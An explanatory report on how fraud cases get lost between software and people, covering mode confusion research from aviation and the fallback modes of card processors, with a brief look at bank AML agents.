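# Mode confusion, handover and escalation failures between people and software in fraud detection

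## How fraud detection divides work between software and people

Fraud detection means finding payments, accounts and claims based on deception, if possible before the money is gone. Banks, online shops and public agencies handle far too many transactions for people to read them all, so software scores each one for risk, lets most through and refuses a few. The doubtful ones go to a human analyst, who reviews and then approves, refuses or escalates them.

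Cases can get lost when they pass between software and people, or from one person or team to another. An analyst may believe that the software has blocked a payment when it has only flagged it, which automation researchers call mode confusion. A warning may wait in a queue that nobody is watching, or two teams may each assume that the other is handling the case. Fraud then gets through even though the software or a colleague had detected it. Similar failures can also harm honest customers, when a payment stays blocked because nobody checked the software's conclusion.

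In this report, an alert is a notice from monitoring software that a transaction or account may involve fraud or another financial crime. A case is an alert, or a group of alerts, opened for a person to investigate. A handover is the transfer of a case, and of responsibility for it, between software and a person or between two people. An escalation is a handover to someone with more authority, expertise or time. A false positive is a legitimate transaction treated as fraud, and a false negative is a fraud treated as legitimate.

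### A card payment at an online shop

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) provides an example from a large, unnamed online merchant. The researchers worked with the merchant and used its data on 231,362 transactions from 26 September to 20 November 2019. When a customer pressed the button to pay, a random forest (a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees) gave the order a score from 0 to 1,000. Two thresholds then split the orders into three groups.

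| Score | Share of transactions | Normal route |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 82.1% | Software approves |
| 500 to 617 | 14.7% (the remainder) | An analyst reviews |
| Above 617 | 3.2% | Software refuses |

The middle range of scores is the review band, in which software sends a transaction to a person instead of deciding alone. A further 6.2% of transactions had scores outside the band but went to review under rules of thumb specific to this merchant. Some of the orders in the table's top and bottom rows therefore reached a person, and an analyst who opened an order with a score of 300 had to understand that a rule, not the model, had sent it.

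The analyst saw the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the device and the history of the card or account. About 15% of the transactions in the review data were fraudulent, so refusing everything would have turned away more than five honest customers for each fraudster. The analyst could approve the transaction, refuse it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who would research further or contact the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalation as taking ten minutes. For simplicity, they assumed that the senior analyst was always right, but they did not measure this. How often analysts escalate depends partly on whether they can see the model's score.

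Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that missing a fraud (a false negative) costs a merchant more than refusing a legitimate order (a false positive). After studying the data and consulting the analysts, they set the cost of a false negative at three times the order's value, because the merchant loses the goods, refunds the card's real owner and pays a surcharge, and a reputation for lax checks attracts more fraud. For a false positive, they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, worth three times the order. The expected cost is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value, or $80 on a $100 order, compared with $300 for a missed fraud.

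With these weights, refusing an order becomes cheaper than approving it when 3*p* is greater than 0.8(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of fraud. The break-even point is about 21%. The average among reviewed orders is 15%, not far below that, so a modest piece of extra evidence can change which decision is right. Paying a person to look makes most sense in such cases. The weights are rough, and they count only the merchant's losses, not the harm a refusal does to an honest customer.

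An escalated order passes from the scoring software to an analyst, then to a senior analyst and perhaps to the customer, whose answer is nearly decisive. An approved order leaves the fraud team. If the approval was wrong, the next person who can notice is the card's owner, when reading a statement. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (2026), a technical article that grew out of a conference talk, explains that confirmation of fraud therefore arrives late, after a complaint or an investigation, and that unreported fraud stays in the model's training data with the label "legitimate".

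The same article separates the score from the policy that interprets it and from the action that follows. A policy can take account of the customer's value, local law and how busy the analysts are, so the same score can lead to different actions on different days. An order with a score of 550 might go to an analyst on an ordinary Tuesday but be let through during a sale, when the queue is full. Such a system has modes, which are states in which the same input or display has a different effect or meaning than in another state. The merchant's analysts described something similar in their own work when Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed them. Managers frequently told them what to aim for, and the expected speed of review could change around Black Friday.

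### A bank transfer

*AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mastercard system that scores customers' transfers to other people's accounts before the money moves and gives the sending bank a live risk signal. The bank may then pause or block the payment. Responsibility is already split between two companies, because Mastercard supplies the score and the bank must decide what to do about it.

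If the bank pauses the transfer, a member of staff takes over and often talks to the customer next. The bank can hold the money only for a limited time, and once the payment goes out, a mistake is hard to undo. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals that covers payment fraud in general, not just transfers. Only 22% of organisations in the survey recovered at least three quarters of what they lost in 2024, down from 41% the year before. Jagtiani and colleagues conclude that banks gain more from slowing down a doubtful payment than from a slightly better prediction.

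Talking to the customer is less useful for detecting fraud in a transfer than in a card order. When a thief uses a stolen card, the cardholder can say they did not place the order. In many transfer scams, the customer believes the fraudster, makes the payment themselves and will vouch for it. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6097394* concerns such a dispute between Starling, a British bank, and a customer named as Mr G. The bank had spoken to him at the time of his sixth payment. It argued that it could not have uncovered the scam from what he said, partly because the other person involved was his friend. An investigator at the ombudsman, which handles complaints against financial firms, recommended a refund of £17,700 plus interest, and Starling disagreed.

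So the transfer can pass from an outside model to the bank's policy, then to a member of staff, then to the customer, and back to the bank, which releases the money or refuses the payment. The conversation with the customer is the weak handover, because the fraudster has misled the person best placed to explain the payment.

### Monitoring accounts after the money has moved

Banks also look for money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds, mostly after the transactions have taken place. Anti-money laundering (AML) software looks for patterns in an account and raises alerts. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) lists the usual next steps as triage, investigation, documentation and a decision. Analysts gather identity files, account history, login and device data, details of the other parties and earlier alerts, and write down their reasoning. They close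 the alert, escalate it, or file a suspicious activity report, which banks must send to the authorities when they suspect financial crime. In Britain the report goes to the National Crime Agency.

Reporting suspicious transactions doesn't require a decision within seconds, and it produces a document rather than a blocked payment, but delay still does damage. In October 2026 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America for failing to promptly report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties After Regulators Identify Serious Anti-Money Laundering* reports that the Treasury found suspicious activity had piled up without investigation, and that the late reports were of limited use to law enforcement.

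Evidence from one kind of work does not automatically apply to the other. An experiment on analysts who judge single orders one after another is weak evidence about an investigator reading months of account history. The outcome of a card order often becomes clear when the owner disputes the charge or doesn't, but a bank may never learn whether the suspicion in a suspicious activity report was right. A waiting payment must eventually go through or be stopped, even if nobody reviews its alert, while an alert about last month's transfers can go unreviewed indefinitely.

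Money-laundering monitoring and payment fraud detection both rely on a threshold, a queue, a person with limited time and a route for escalating cases. A failure at a bank's money-laundering desk is therefore good evidence that this structure can fail in a particular way, but poor evidence of how often it fails that way when software and staff are stopping payments. This matters because much of the best-documented material concerns money laundering, where regulators publish findings against named banks, and a good deal of it concerns software that follows fixed rules.

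### What language-model agents had changed by 2026

In 2019, the merchant's software produced a number and people read the records. By 2026, some banks had given part of that reading to agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out several steps of a task without a person directing each one. In alert review, agents gather and summarise records, then propose that an analyst close or escalate the alert, though some make that decision themselves.

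Two products divide the work very differently. The technology company FIS sells an agent for money-laundering investigations, built on Anthropic's Claude models, which Amalgamated Bank in the United States was deploying in late 2026. The agent only makes recommendations, and an analyst must confirm every closure, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). Starling's agent takes an alert from the monitoring system, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not disclosed how far people review those decisions, The Paypers noted. If nobody does, a person takes over a case only when the agent escalates it. Commerzbank describes a stricter division. "All judgments remain with our team," the bank's Hans-Georg Beyer said in a McKinsey report covered in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction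 monitoring workload by up to 50%*.

Estimates of how common these arrangements are depend on who is surveyed. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is based on its fourth survey, run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Of the 196 respondents, 105 completed the full questionnaire. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reported that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and that 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reported that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes or initiate payments, even counting planned uses.

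The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives lower figures for the use of agents: 57% of financial technology firms and 45% of traditional institutions. Its 352 respondents volunteered and reported on themselves between October 2025 and January 2026. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* (November 2026) covered research in which only 13% of Hong Kong institutions had adopted agents and another 56% planned to. The institutions' priorities for agents included work on customer identity and money laundering.

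The samples and questions differ, so the 13% and 80% figures can't be used to rank countries. More importantly, all these adoption figures cover every use of agents, from writing code to answering customers, and none gives the share of fraud or money-laundering alerts that an agent closes alone. The British figures suggest that full delegation was still unusual among the firms that answered, although a firm might not count closing an alert as "approving a customer outcome".

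Early research gives some reason for caution about delegating work to software. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system that had to cite evidence for each recommendation and list any contradictory or missing evidence. It scored 0.98 out of 1 for the validity of its citations. On deciding which alerts to escalate, it scored an F1 of 0.62, a measure that combines the share of its proposed escalations that were right with the share of necessary escalations it found. A recommendation can therefore cite valid evidence and still be wrong about whether to escalate, and an analyst who checks only the citations would miss the error.

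The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers meetings with regulated firms in late 2025. Participants said that AI agents challenge the idea of a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the whole system instead.

### Where a case can be lost

On the routes described above, a case can disappear at five points.

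- Staff may not notice which mode the software is in. Jagtiani and colleagues propose that an AI assistant which does no better than the old process after four weeks should switch automatically to "read-only mode", with staff going back to manual review. An analyst who misses the switch could take the absence of a recommendation for a sign that nothing is wrong.
- An alert may expire before anyone decides it. The system then applies its default on expiry, which may be to pay, to refuse or to close, and a shortage of staff has in effect decided the case.
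- An analyst may have doubts and not escalate, because escalation is slow or because nobody has said where the case should go. The FCA found firms that had deployed AI tools before settling their governance and then had no clear route for raising problems, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reported.
- Software may close an alert, or never pass it on. An agent can do this case by case. A suppression rule, an instruction to close or withhold alerts of a given kind without review, does it wholesale, and so does a threshold set too high. When Bank of America finally lowered its thresholds, it projected twice as many investigations and a need for roughly 750 more staff, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026).
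- A person may review the case without deciding anything. The analyst confirms whatever the agent proposed, or opens the file after the money has left, or lacks the authority to overturn the result. The file then carries a reviewer's name, and the software's answer stands.

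## What human-factors research found about mode confusion

Mode confusion means losing track of which mode a machine is in. Researchers had described it by the early 1980s, and most of the evidence about it comes from aircraft cockpits. In 1981, the psychologist Donald Norman classified slips (actions that a person did not intend). One kind was the mode error, in which someone does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another.

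In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) describe a universal remote control that operates a television, a video recorder, a stereo and a cable box. Someone who has started a film in video-recorder mode presses "mute" to take a phone call, and nothing happens, because the button works only in television mode. The remote has no display and its buttons don't stay down, so the user can only tell the current mode by remembering which mode button they pressed last. Citing Norman, Andre and Degani argue that every added function adds modes while the number of buttons stays small, so the same button comes to have more meanings.

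### Pilots and automation that changes mode by itself

Cockpit automation often changes mode without anyone pressing a button, and from the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how this affected pilots. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on interviews with pilots, instructors and training managers, surveys about cockpit automation, reports of incidents on scheduled flights, and observations of crews using the automation in flight simulators. Pilots describing incidents kept asking the same questions, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

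Woods and Sarter called these events automation surprises. The automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. In full-mission simulations, crews had various problems that the researchers traced to the automation's design and to training. The same problems occasionally occurred on real flights, usually without harm, but they contributed to a few near misses and accidents. This kind of evidence can show that a problem recurs, but it does not reliably show how often.

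Crews rarely discovered their mistake from the displays. They usually noticed it when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover. An analyst who wrongly believes that software has blocked a payment is in a worse position, because there is no physical movement to alert them.

According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, they don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Automation that acts without an instruction also changes the kind of error people make, as two cases in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) illustrate.

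In 1992 an Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night in poor weather. The crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but they had confused two descent modes, and the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed and 87 people died. The crew had made an error of commission, or wrong action, by entering a number that would have been right in the other mode.

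The other case involved an MD-88 that was supposed to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain had set the autopilot's capture mode, which levels the aircraft at a chosen altitude. He then adjusted the vertical speed, which disarmed the capture mode without his knowledge, and the aircraft climbed dangerously past 5,000 feet. The crew had no reason to think they needed to level it off by hand, so they made an error of omission, a failure to do something necessary.

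If a machine changes mode only on command, its user can keep track of the mode by remembering their commands. If it can also change mode because of a sensor reading, or as a side effect of another command, the user has to watch for changes they did not ask for. A user who misses one is left waiting for the machine to do a job that is now theirs. Watching is hardest in unusual or fast-moving situations, when it also matters most. Woods and Sarter observed that people have more to monitor and communicate in these situations, so awkward automation adds work when they have little attention to spare.

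### A cruise control drawn as states and transitions

To find where a mode error can arise, researchers draw the machine as a set of states, linked by the events that move it from one to another. They then draw the user's understanding in the same way and compare the two. Andre and Degani did this for a car's cruise control, after an incident that happened to Degani. They combined what the machine was doing with what the driver was doing, which gave five levels.

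| Level | State of the cruise control | Driver's part in controlling speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Full control |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | Full control |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored | Full control |
| 4 | On, with a speed stored, and engaged | Overriding it with the accelerator |
| 5 | On, engaged and controlling the speed | None |

Degani was driving on a motorway on a rainy night, in traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour. He switched on the cruise control and pressed the button that sets the speed, which took the car from level 2 straight to level 5. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60, which put the car at level 4. When he reached his exit about ten miles later, he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and the car had no indicator to show this.

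The driver took his foot off the accelerator, expecting to coast down the ramp and take the bend at the end slowly. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control started to drive it again. He lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

In the diagram, the jolt is the transition from level 4 back to level 5. This is the only transition that happens without the driver pressing a pedal or a button. Degani was behaving as though the car were at level 1 or 2, where it would have kept slowing down.

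The last step is to compare the two descriptions using only what the driver can see. The controls look the same at level 2 and level 4, but lifting the foot can have different results, and nothing in the car shows the driver which to expect. Andre and Degani call such a system non-deterministic for its user, although the machine follows fixed rules. They deliberately left the driver's memory out of the analysis because they held that a display should make memory unnecessary. Without relying on memory, even a driver who understood the cruise control perfectly could not have predicted what it would do.

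Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, call all the information available to a person at a given moment the person's local state. A person can't distinguish between two situations that produce the same local state, however different they are. For instance, a driver whose brake-fluid light is off can't tell whether the system is sound, the fluid is leaking but still above the warning level, or the light has failed. They call an operator's knowledge adequate if it always allows the operator to recognise that the system is behaving wrongly. The operator doesn't need to know everything about the machine, but the interface has to distinguish dangerous states from safe ones.

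### How model checking searches for mismatches

Researchers can analyse a cruise control on paper, but an autopilot has too many combinations of modes for that. They therefore turned to model checking, in which a program explores every reachable state of a formal model and tests a condition in each.

Bredereke and Lankenau use a small example to explain what such a program looks for. A machine has four modes, but its user's mental model has only three. The user can enter *a* or *b*, and the machine outputs *x*, *y* or *z*. If the user enters *a* four times, the machine outputs *x, y, z, x*, as the user expects. If the user enters *a, b, a, a*, the machine outputs *x, y, z, z*, but the user still expects *x, y, z, x*. The *b* put the machine into the mode that the user doesn't know about, but the user couldn't notice until the fourth input, because the second and third outputs were the expected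 ones.

A tester who tried only the most common sequence would miss this fault. The model checker begins with the machine and the mental model in their starting states and applies every possible input to the pair. It repeats this for each new pair of states until no new ones appear. If it reaches a pair in which the machine can do something the mental model rules out, it reports the sequence of inputs that led there. For Degani's car, it would find the fault when the speed falls while the machine is at level 4 and the driver believes it is at level 2. Wang and Pinto (2023) explain in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that a simulation tests the scenarios somebody chose, whereas a formal analysis can prove that a property holds in every environment the model includes.

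Bredereke and Lankenau describe different ways researchers have set up the comparison. Degani and Michael Heymann modelled the machine and the user separately, combined the two models and searched for combined states that indicate confusion. The computer scientist John Rushby and his colleagues wrote the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as a single set of rules for a tool called Murφ, and added conditions that should always hold. Rushby later accepted that keeping the autopilot and the mental model separate is better, as this makes it clearer whose behaviour each rule describes.

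All of these methods depend on a description of what the user believes. Researchers extract one from training manuals, from interviews or by watching people work, and each source has drawbacks. A manual describes what users ought to believe, which may differ from what they do believe. People also learn and forget, and while doing a task they think only about the parts of the system that seem relevant to it. Bredereke and Lankenau accept that such models are imperfect but argue that a mismatch found in one is still worth fixing, since other users may well run into it. However, finding no mismatch rules out confusion only for users whose beliefs match the model.

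### Bredereke and Lankenau's definition

Bredereke and Lankenau found that the literature had no rigorous definition of mode confusion, and they built one from the principle that the user must not be surprised. Their definition compares the machine's behaviour as the user perceives it (*R*) with the behaviour the user expects (*M*). Both include only behaviour relevant to safety.

A trace is a sequence of events that a system can produce. A failure, in the technical sense used here, is a trace paired with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform after it. The user is safe from mode confusion when both of these conditions hold:

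traces(*R*) ⊆ traces(*M*)

failures(*R*) ⊆ failures(*M*)

The condition on traces means that the machine never does anything the user's model rules out, and the condition on failures means that it never fails to do anything the model requires. A mode confusion occurs when either condition breaks. If the same comparison fails with the irrelevant details left in, the result is an automation surprise. Every mode confusion is therefore an automation surprise, but not every automation surprise is a mode confusion. A mode, on this definition, is a set of possible future behaviours. Two states count as different modes only if the machine could later behave differently in a way that matters for safety.

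Under this definition, the user's mental model must allow for everything the machine does, but it may also allow for things the machine doesn't do. Other researchers who used model checkers required the machine and the mental model to be equivalent, which Bredereke and Lankenau think demands too much. For example, someone who dials a number knows they will hear either a ringing tone or an engaged tone, and neither will surprise them even though they can't predict which it will be. Users can safely be unsure what a machine will do as long as they know they are unsure, although keeping several possibilities in mind takes effort and makes mistakes more likely.

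Each part of the comparison can go wrong, and this gives a classification by cause:

- The user has incorrect knowledge of the machine or its surroundings.
- The user knows the machine but wrongly leaves out something that matters for safety when simplifying that knowledge for the task at hand.
- The user fails to observe an event, because it is out of sight or because they are distracted or overloaded.
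- The user has the right model and makes a mistake in applying it, for instance by forgetting which mode the machine was in.

Degani's lapse belongs under the last of these, since he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. Yet a dashboard light would probably have prevented the incident, and a missing light is a problem of observation. Identifying the type of failure therefore isn't enough to decide how to fix it. Bredereke and Lankenau mostly recommend changing the machine by removing hidden choices where possible, giving the user a visible or audible sign of those that remain, and checking that people notice it.

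They applied this thinking to Rolland, an electric wheelchair with sensors and software that automatically takes over the steering to avoid obstacles. A user who didn't notice the takeover would keep the joystick where it was, and the chair would continue in the wrong direction after the detour. The developers therefore made the software return to the original heading unless the user moves the joystick, so the user doesn't have to notice the mode change.

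The approach covers only one human controller and one automated one, but the card order in the previous section could pass through a fraud model, a merchant's rule, an analyst and a senior analyst, and the two analysts could have different ideas of what had been done at the other steps. Bredereke and Lankenau say that models with more controllers can be translated into this form. The approach also assumes that the user's mental model stays the same over time.

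### Faulty knowledge, sensemaking or bad design

The formal work shows where a machine's behavior can differ from what its user expects. Whether to blame the user's knowledge, the circumstances or the designer is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from asking pilots.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested pilots' knowledge directly in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of aircraft behaving unexpectedly while the automation was working properly, and asked for as many explanations as the pilots could think of. Of the questionnaires, 178 were usable. Every pilot explained the takeoff scenario, and half explained each of the others.

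| Scenario | What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Localizer intercept | Overshot the line of approach after a sharp turn | 83.1% |
| Altitude capture | Ignored a new altitude and went on climbing | 49.4% |
| Takeoff default | Flew straight ahead when told to turn | 48.3% |
| Runway change | Kept its heading after the pilot entered a new runway | 29.2% |
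| Vertical navigation | Missed the height restrictions on a programmed descent | 21.3% |

Overshooting the line of approach is easy to explain because a pilot flying by hand could do it too. The two scenarios with the worst results depend on calculations inside the flight management computer that the pilot can't see. After a change of runway, for example, the computer may find a gap in the flight plan and continue on the last good heading. This doesn't happen if the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share.

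Neither rank, flying hours nor the source of a pilot's training predicted the quality of the answers, although the captains had spent an average of 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers 2,080. The questionnaire asked pilots to explain each event even if it could not happen in the aircraft they currently flew, so some of the wrong answers may concern unfamiliar equipment. Even so, results like these are hard to attribute to a few careless individuals.

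Rushby attributes most of the surprises in the literature to bad design. Bredereke and Lankenau quote him describing automation "so poor that no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". The runway scenario fits this description well, but the cruise control fits it less well, because its five levels are easy to learn and the fault lies in what the car shows the driver. Mauro and colleagues instead use their results to argue for training that explains what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is and what it does on reaching or missing that target. They doubt that anyone can make the automation much simpler, since flying is complicated. Their study tested neither better design nor better training, so it can't show which would work better.

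Woods and Sarter treat a surprise as a breakdown in coordination within a team of pilots and automation, instead of choosing which of the two to blame. They criticise designers who respond to an incident by saying that the system "performed as designed".

In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), De Boer and Dekker tried to test two rival accounts against each other. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey locate the problem in the individual, arguing that people who trust a system too much become complacent and stop checking it, a tendency related to automation bias. Amy Rankin and colleagues focus on sensemaking, the continuous effort to fit what one sees with what one expects. On their account, people interpret events through their current understanding until something clashes with it so badly that they have to revise it. Faulty mental models belong to the sensemaking account, so De Boer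 and Dekker were comparing misunderstanding with complacency, not with individual error in general.

De Boer and Dekker used a questionnaire filled in by 200 airline pilots, who were recruited through the Dutch pilots' association, pilot websites and preflight briefings. It asked them to recall the last time they had said something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described an event. The researchers derived three predictions from the rival accounts.

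De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if complacency were the cause, a surprise should sharply reduce a pilot's trust in the automation. But 59% of pilots reported no change, and only 9% chose a rating in the upper half of the six-point scale. They also expected a complacent pilot to need a warning from an alarm or a colleague, but 89% of the 176 who answered had noticed the problem themselves. An alerting system had warned 7%, and a fellow pilot 5%. The last prediction concerned causes. Pilots could name more than one cause per event, and they cited "system malfunction" in 63% of events, wrong manual input in 24% and lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in 19%. De Boer and Dekker give 12% for too much trust and 8% for poor awareness of the situation. They concluded that the data fitted the sensemaking account on all three points.

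The result on causes is weaker than it looks because the percentages are shares of different totals. The 12% and 8% are shares of all 315 reasons that pilots gave, whereas the 63% can only be a share of the 180 events. Pilots named too much trust in 38 events, or 21%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, as seems likely, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. In a separate question about surprises in general, however, they rated lack of knowledge as the more frequent cause (3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale).

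The largest category, "system malfunction", is harder to interpret. De Boer and Dekker counted these answers as misunderstandings by the pilots, because aircraft systems rarely break and designers have to meet strict requirements. This is a reasonable guess, but the questionnaire didn't test it, and some of those pilots may have met the kind of bad design that Rushby describes. The statistical tests show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, which could be true under either account.

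De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that the pilots volunteered and reported on themselves from memory, and that people may prefer to remember having solved a problem unaided. Pilots could also report only the surprises they eventually noticed, and the most complacent pilots are the least likely to notice them. The survey therefore gives some support to the view that misunderstanding matters in routine flying, but it doesn't rule out that complacency matters too.

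The survey is more useful as a measure of how common surprises are. In *Automation surprise*, the main report on the survey, de Boer and Hurts estimated about three per pilot per year, rarely with serious consequences. According to De Boer and Dekker, 90% of the events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and one event led to damage. A fraud desk that counted only its losses would miss almost all the times its staff misread the system.

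### What counts as an automation failure

In both the MD-88 and Degani's car, the equipment did what its designers had programmed it to do. Researchers disagree about whether to call this an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that their field has explained the term so poorly that it is unclear which failures are suitable for testing theories about human performance. They use three aviation events to challenge narrow definitions. Their taxonomy separates isolated component faults, faults in how automated functions work together, breakdowns between people and automation, and slips by people and organisations.

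van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule*, think that this scheme sorts failures by their visible symptoms, and propose one based on mechanisms. They distinguish basic failures such as a broken sensor, failures that designers cause by not foreseeing a situation, failures of coordination, and systemic failures in which several automated functions interfere with one another. Mode confusion with autopilots goes under coordination, because the modes are numerous and complex conditions govern the switches between them, often automatically.

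Their main example, the Boeing 737 MAX, shows how easily the categories overlap. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, but only if the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. In two fatal crashes, the sensor wrongly signalled a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft was climbing normally. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person watching the signal would have realised that the sensor was faulty, but the pilots' instruments did not show the signal. A broken part, an unforeseen situation and a missing display all contributed. Boeing's revised version acts only if two sensors agree and it has not already acted in the same event. This makes it safer when a sensor fails, but gives pilots five conditions to keep track of instead of three.

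Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has broken down or is working as designed, and that classifying failures is secondary. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sees advantages in keeping several definitions of automation failure and points out that the choice of words affects who gets blamed. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, proposes studying whole systems of people and machines instead of one operator and one machine. Cooke's approach is the closest fit for a bank's fraud operation, where the person confused about a mode may never have touched the software that changed it.

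## Modes in fraud-detection systems and how staff lose track of them

The mode of a payment system can change because a server at another company took too long to answer. An analyst who opens the case an hour later has only the record to go by, whereas a pilot who misreads a mode is at least in front of the machine. Card networks and processors publish technical documentation that explains what triggers such changes and what each one leaves in the record, but it can't show what analysts believe when they read that record. Applying the aviation concept of mode confusion to fraud operations is therefore largely an inference from the documented behaviour of payment systems and from studies of pilots.

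*On human-centred security* (Beggs, Tucker and Wang, 2024) defines a mode as a part of a security system with its own objectives, data and algorithms. It applies this definition to three scenarios, including the sorting of data about many individuals to find "persons of interest". The paper presents a mathematical framework and does not study how staff behave. One of its principles is that a system can be in several modes at once, and each combination is itself a mode. A fraud system with four independent on-off settings has sixteen combinations, and an analyst may need to know which one applied when a payment arrived.

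### Settings that the bank or merchant controls

A fraud rule can run in monitoring mode, where a match raises an alert but the payment goes ahead, or in blocking mode, where a match also stops the payment. Staff normally switch modes by editing a setting, for example after a trial of a new rule. No outside company is involved, so the firm's own procedures determine whether analysts hear about the change. Products display different information, but an alert that gives only the rule's name and the score looks the same in both modes. An analyst who thinks a monitoring rule is blocking payments may leave a fraud for later because the money seems safe. An analyst who makes the opposite mistake treats the case as record-keeping while an honest customer's payment stays blocked.

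Analysts can also review a payment before or after the money moves. If the software holds the payment for review, the analyst's refusal stops it, but once the money has moved, a refusal can only start an attempt to recover it or restrict the account. A firm might switch between the two depending on payment type or queue length. The analyst needs to see whether the money has moved, which a label such as "in review" doesn't show.

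### Fallback rules and stand-in authorisation

Other mode changes happen without anyone at the bank choosing them. When a customer pays by card, the card network (such as Visa) asks the issuer, the bank or company that provided the card, to approve the payment. If the issuer's system doesn't respond in time, another company's system approves or declines the payment. This is called stand-in authorisation when the card network does it. Processors, which run card technology for issuers, offer similar fallbacks.

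The table draws on documentation from two processors (Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* and Marqeta's *Commando Mode*) and on two guides to network stand-in (Fiserv's *Stand-in Details* and Paymentology's *Stand-in Processing*). Marqeta's time limit comes from its *Error Handling in Europe*.

| Who decides | Trigger | Mark in the record | How the issuer finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, by a default or preset rules | No valid answer from the issuer's system within 2 seconds | `webhook_timeout` or `webhook_error` | A message after the decision |
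| Marqeta, automatically | A connection error, an answer slower than 3 seconds or another error, depending on the settings | `COMMANDO_AUTO` | Messages that Marqeta stores and resends |
| Marqeta, manually | Someone turns the mode on, typically for planned downtime | `COMMANDO_MANUAL` | As above, and the settings can show who made the change and why |
| The card network, for the issuer | The issuer times out or is unavailable | For Visa, code 1 or 4 (code 5 means that the issuer answered) | A queued message once the issuer's system is back |
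| The card network, for Stripe | The network can't reach Stripe | `network_fallback` | A message after the decision |

In each of these cases, a mark in the record distinguishes the fallback from a normal decision, but the more prominent fields can mislead because they don't show the difference. Stripe tells its customers not to rely on the field `approved` to judge whether their connection is working, because the fallback can approve a payment during an error. The field is also "false" both when a payment is waiting for an answer and when someone has declined it, and only a separate status field shows which.

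The mark may also be missing from the analyst's screen. Stripe (2025) introduced the `network_fallback` label in March of that year and told customers to update any software that expected a fixed list of reasons. The processor Galileo only sends issuers the codes that explain a stand-in decision if a particular parameter is on.

Marqeta's status field, `commando_enabled`, is harder to interpret. It shows whether Commando Mode, the company's name for its fallback, is on. When the field is "true", Marqeta decides every transaction if the issuer has chosen the manual version, but is only standing by if the issuer has chosen the automatic one. According to Marqeta, a connection error starts the fallback whenever the automatic criteria are active, even if the field is "false". Someone who checks only this field therefore can't tell whose rules are deciding payments, but can find out from the mark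 on an individual transaction.

Suspending a card normally stops further purchases, but Marqeta lets an issuer configure its fallback, Commando Mode, to ignore the suspension. If Commando Mode starts while that setting is on, a thief can keep using a card that an analyst has already suspended. The analyst did what would be right in normal operation, which is what Norman meant by a mode error.

Some spending limits apply only during Commando Mode, but they count everything in the current period, including purchases made before the mode started. A daily limit that takes effect one second before midnight, Universal Time, therefore includes all purchases since the previous midnight. A customer whose spending was acceptable all day could be over the limit as soon as the mode starts, and an analyst who didn't know about the switch might mistake the refusal for a sign of fraud.

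### Stand-in decisions are not fraud decisions

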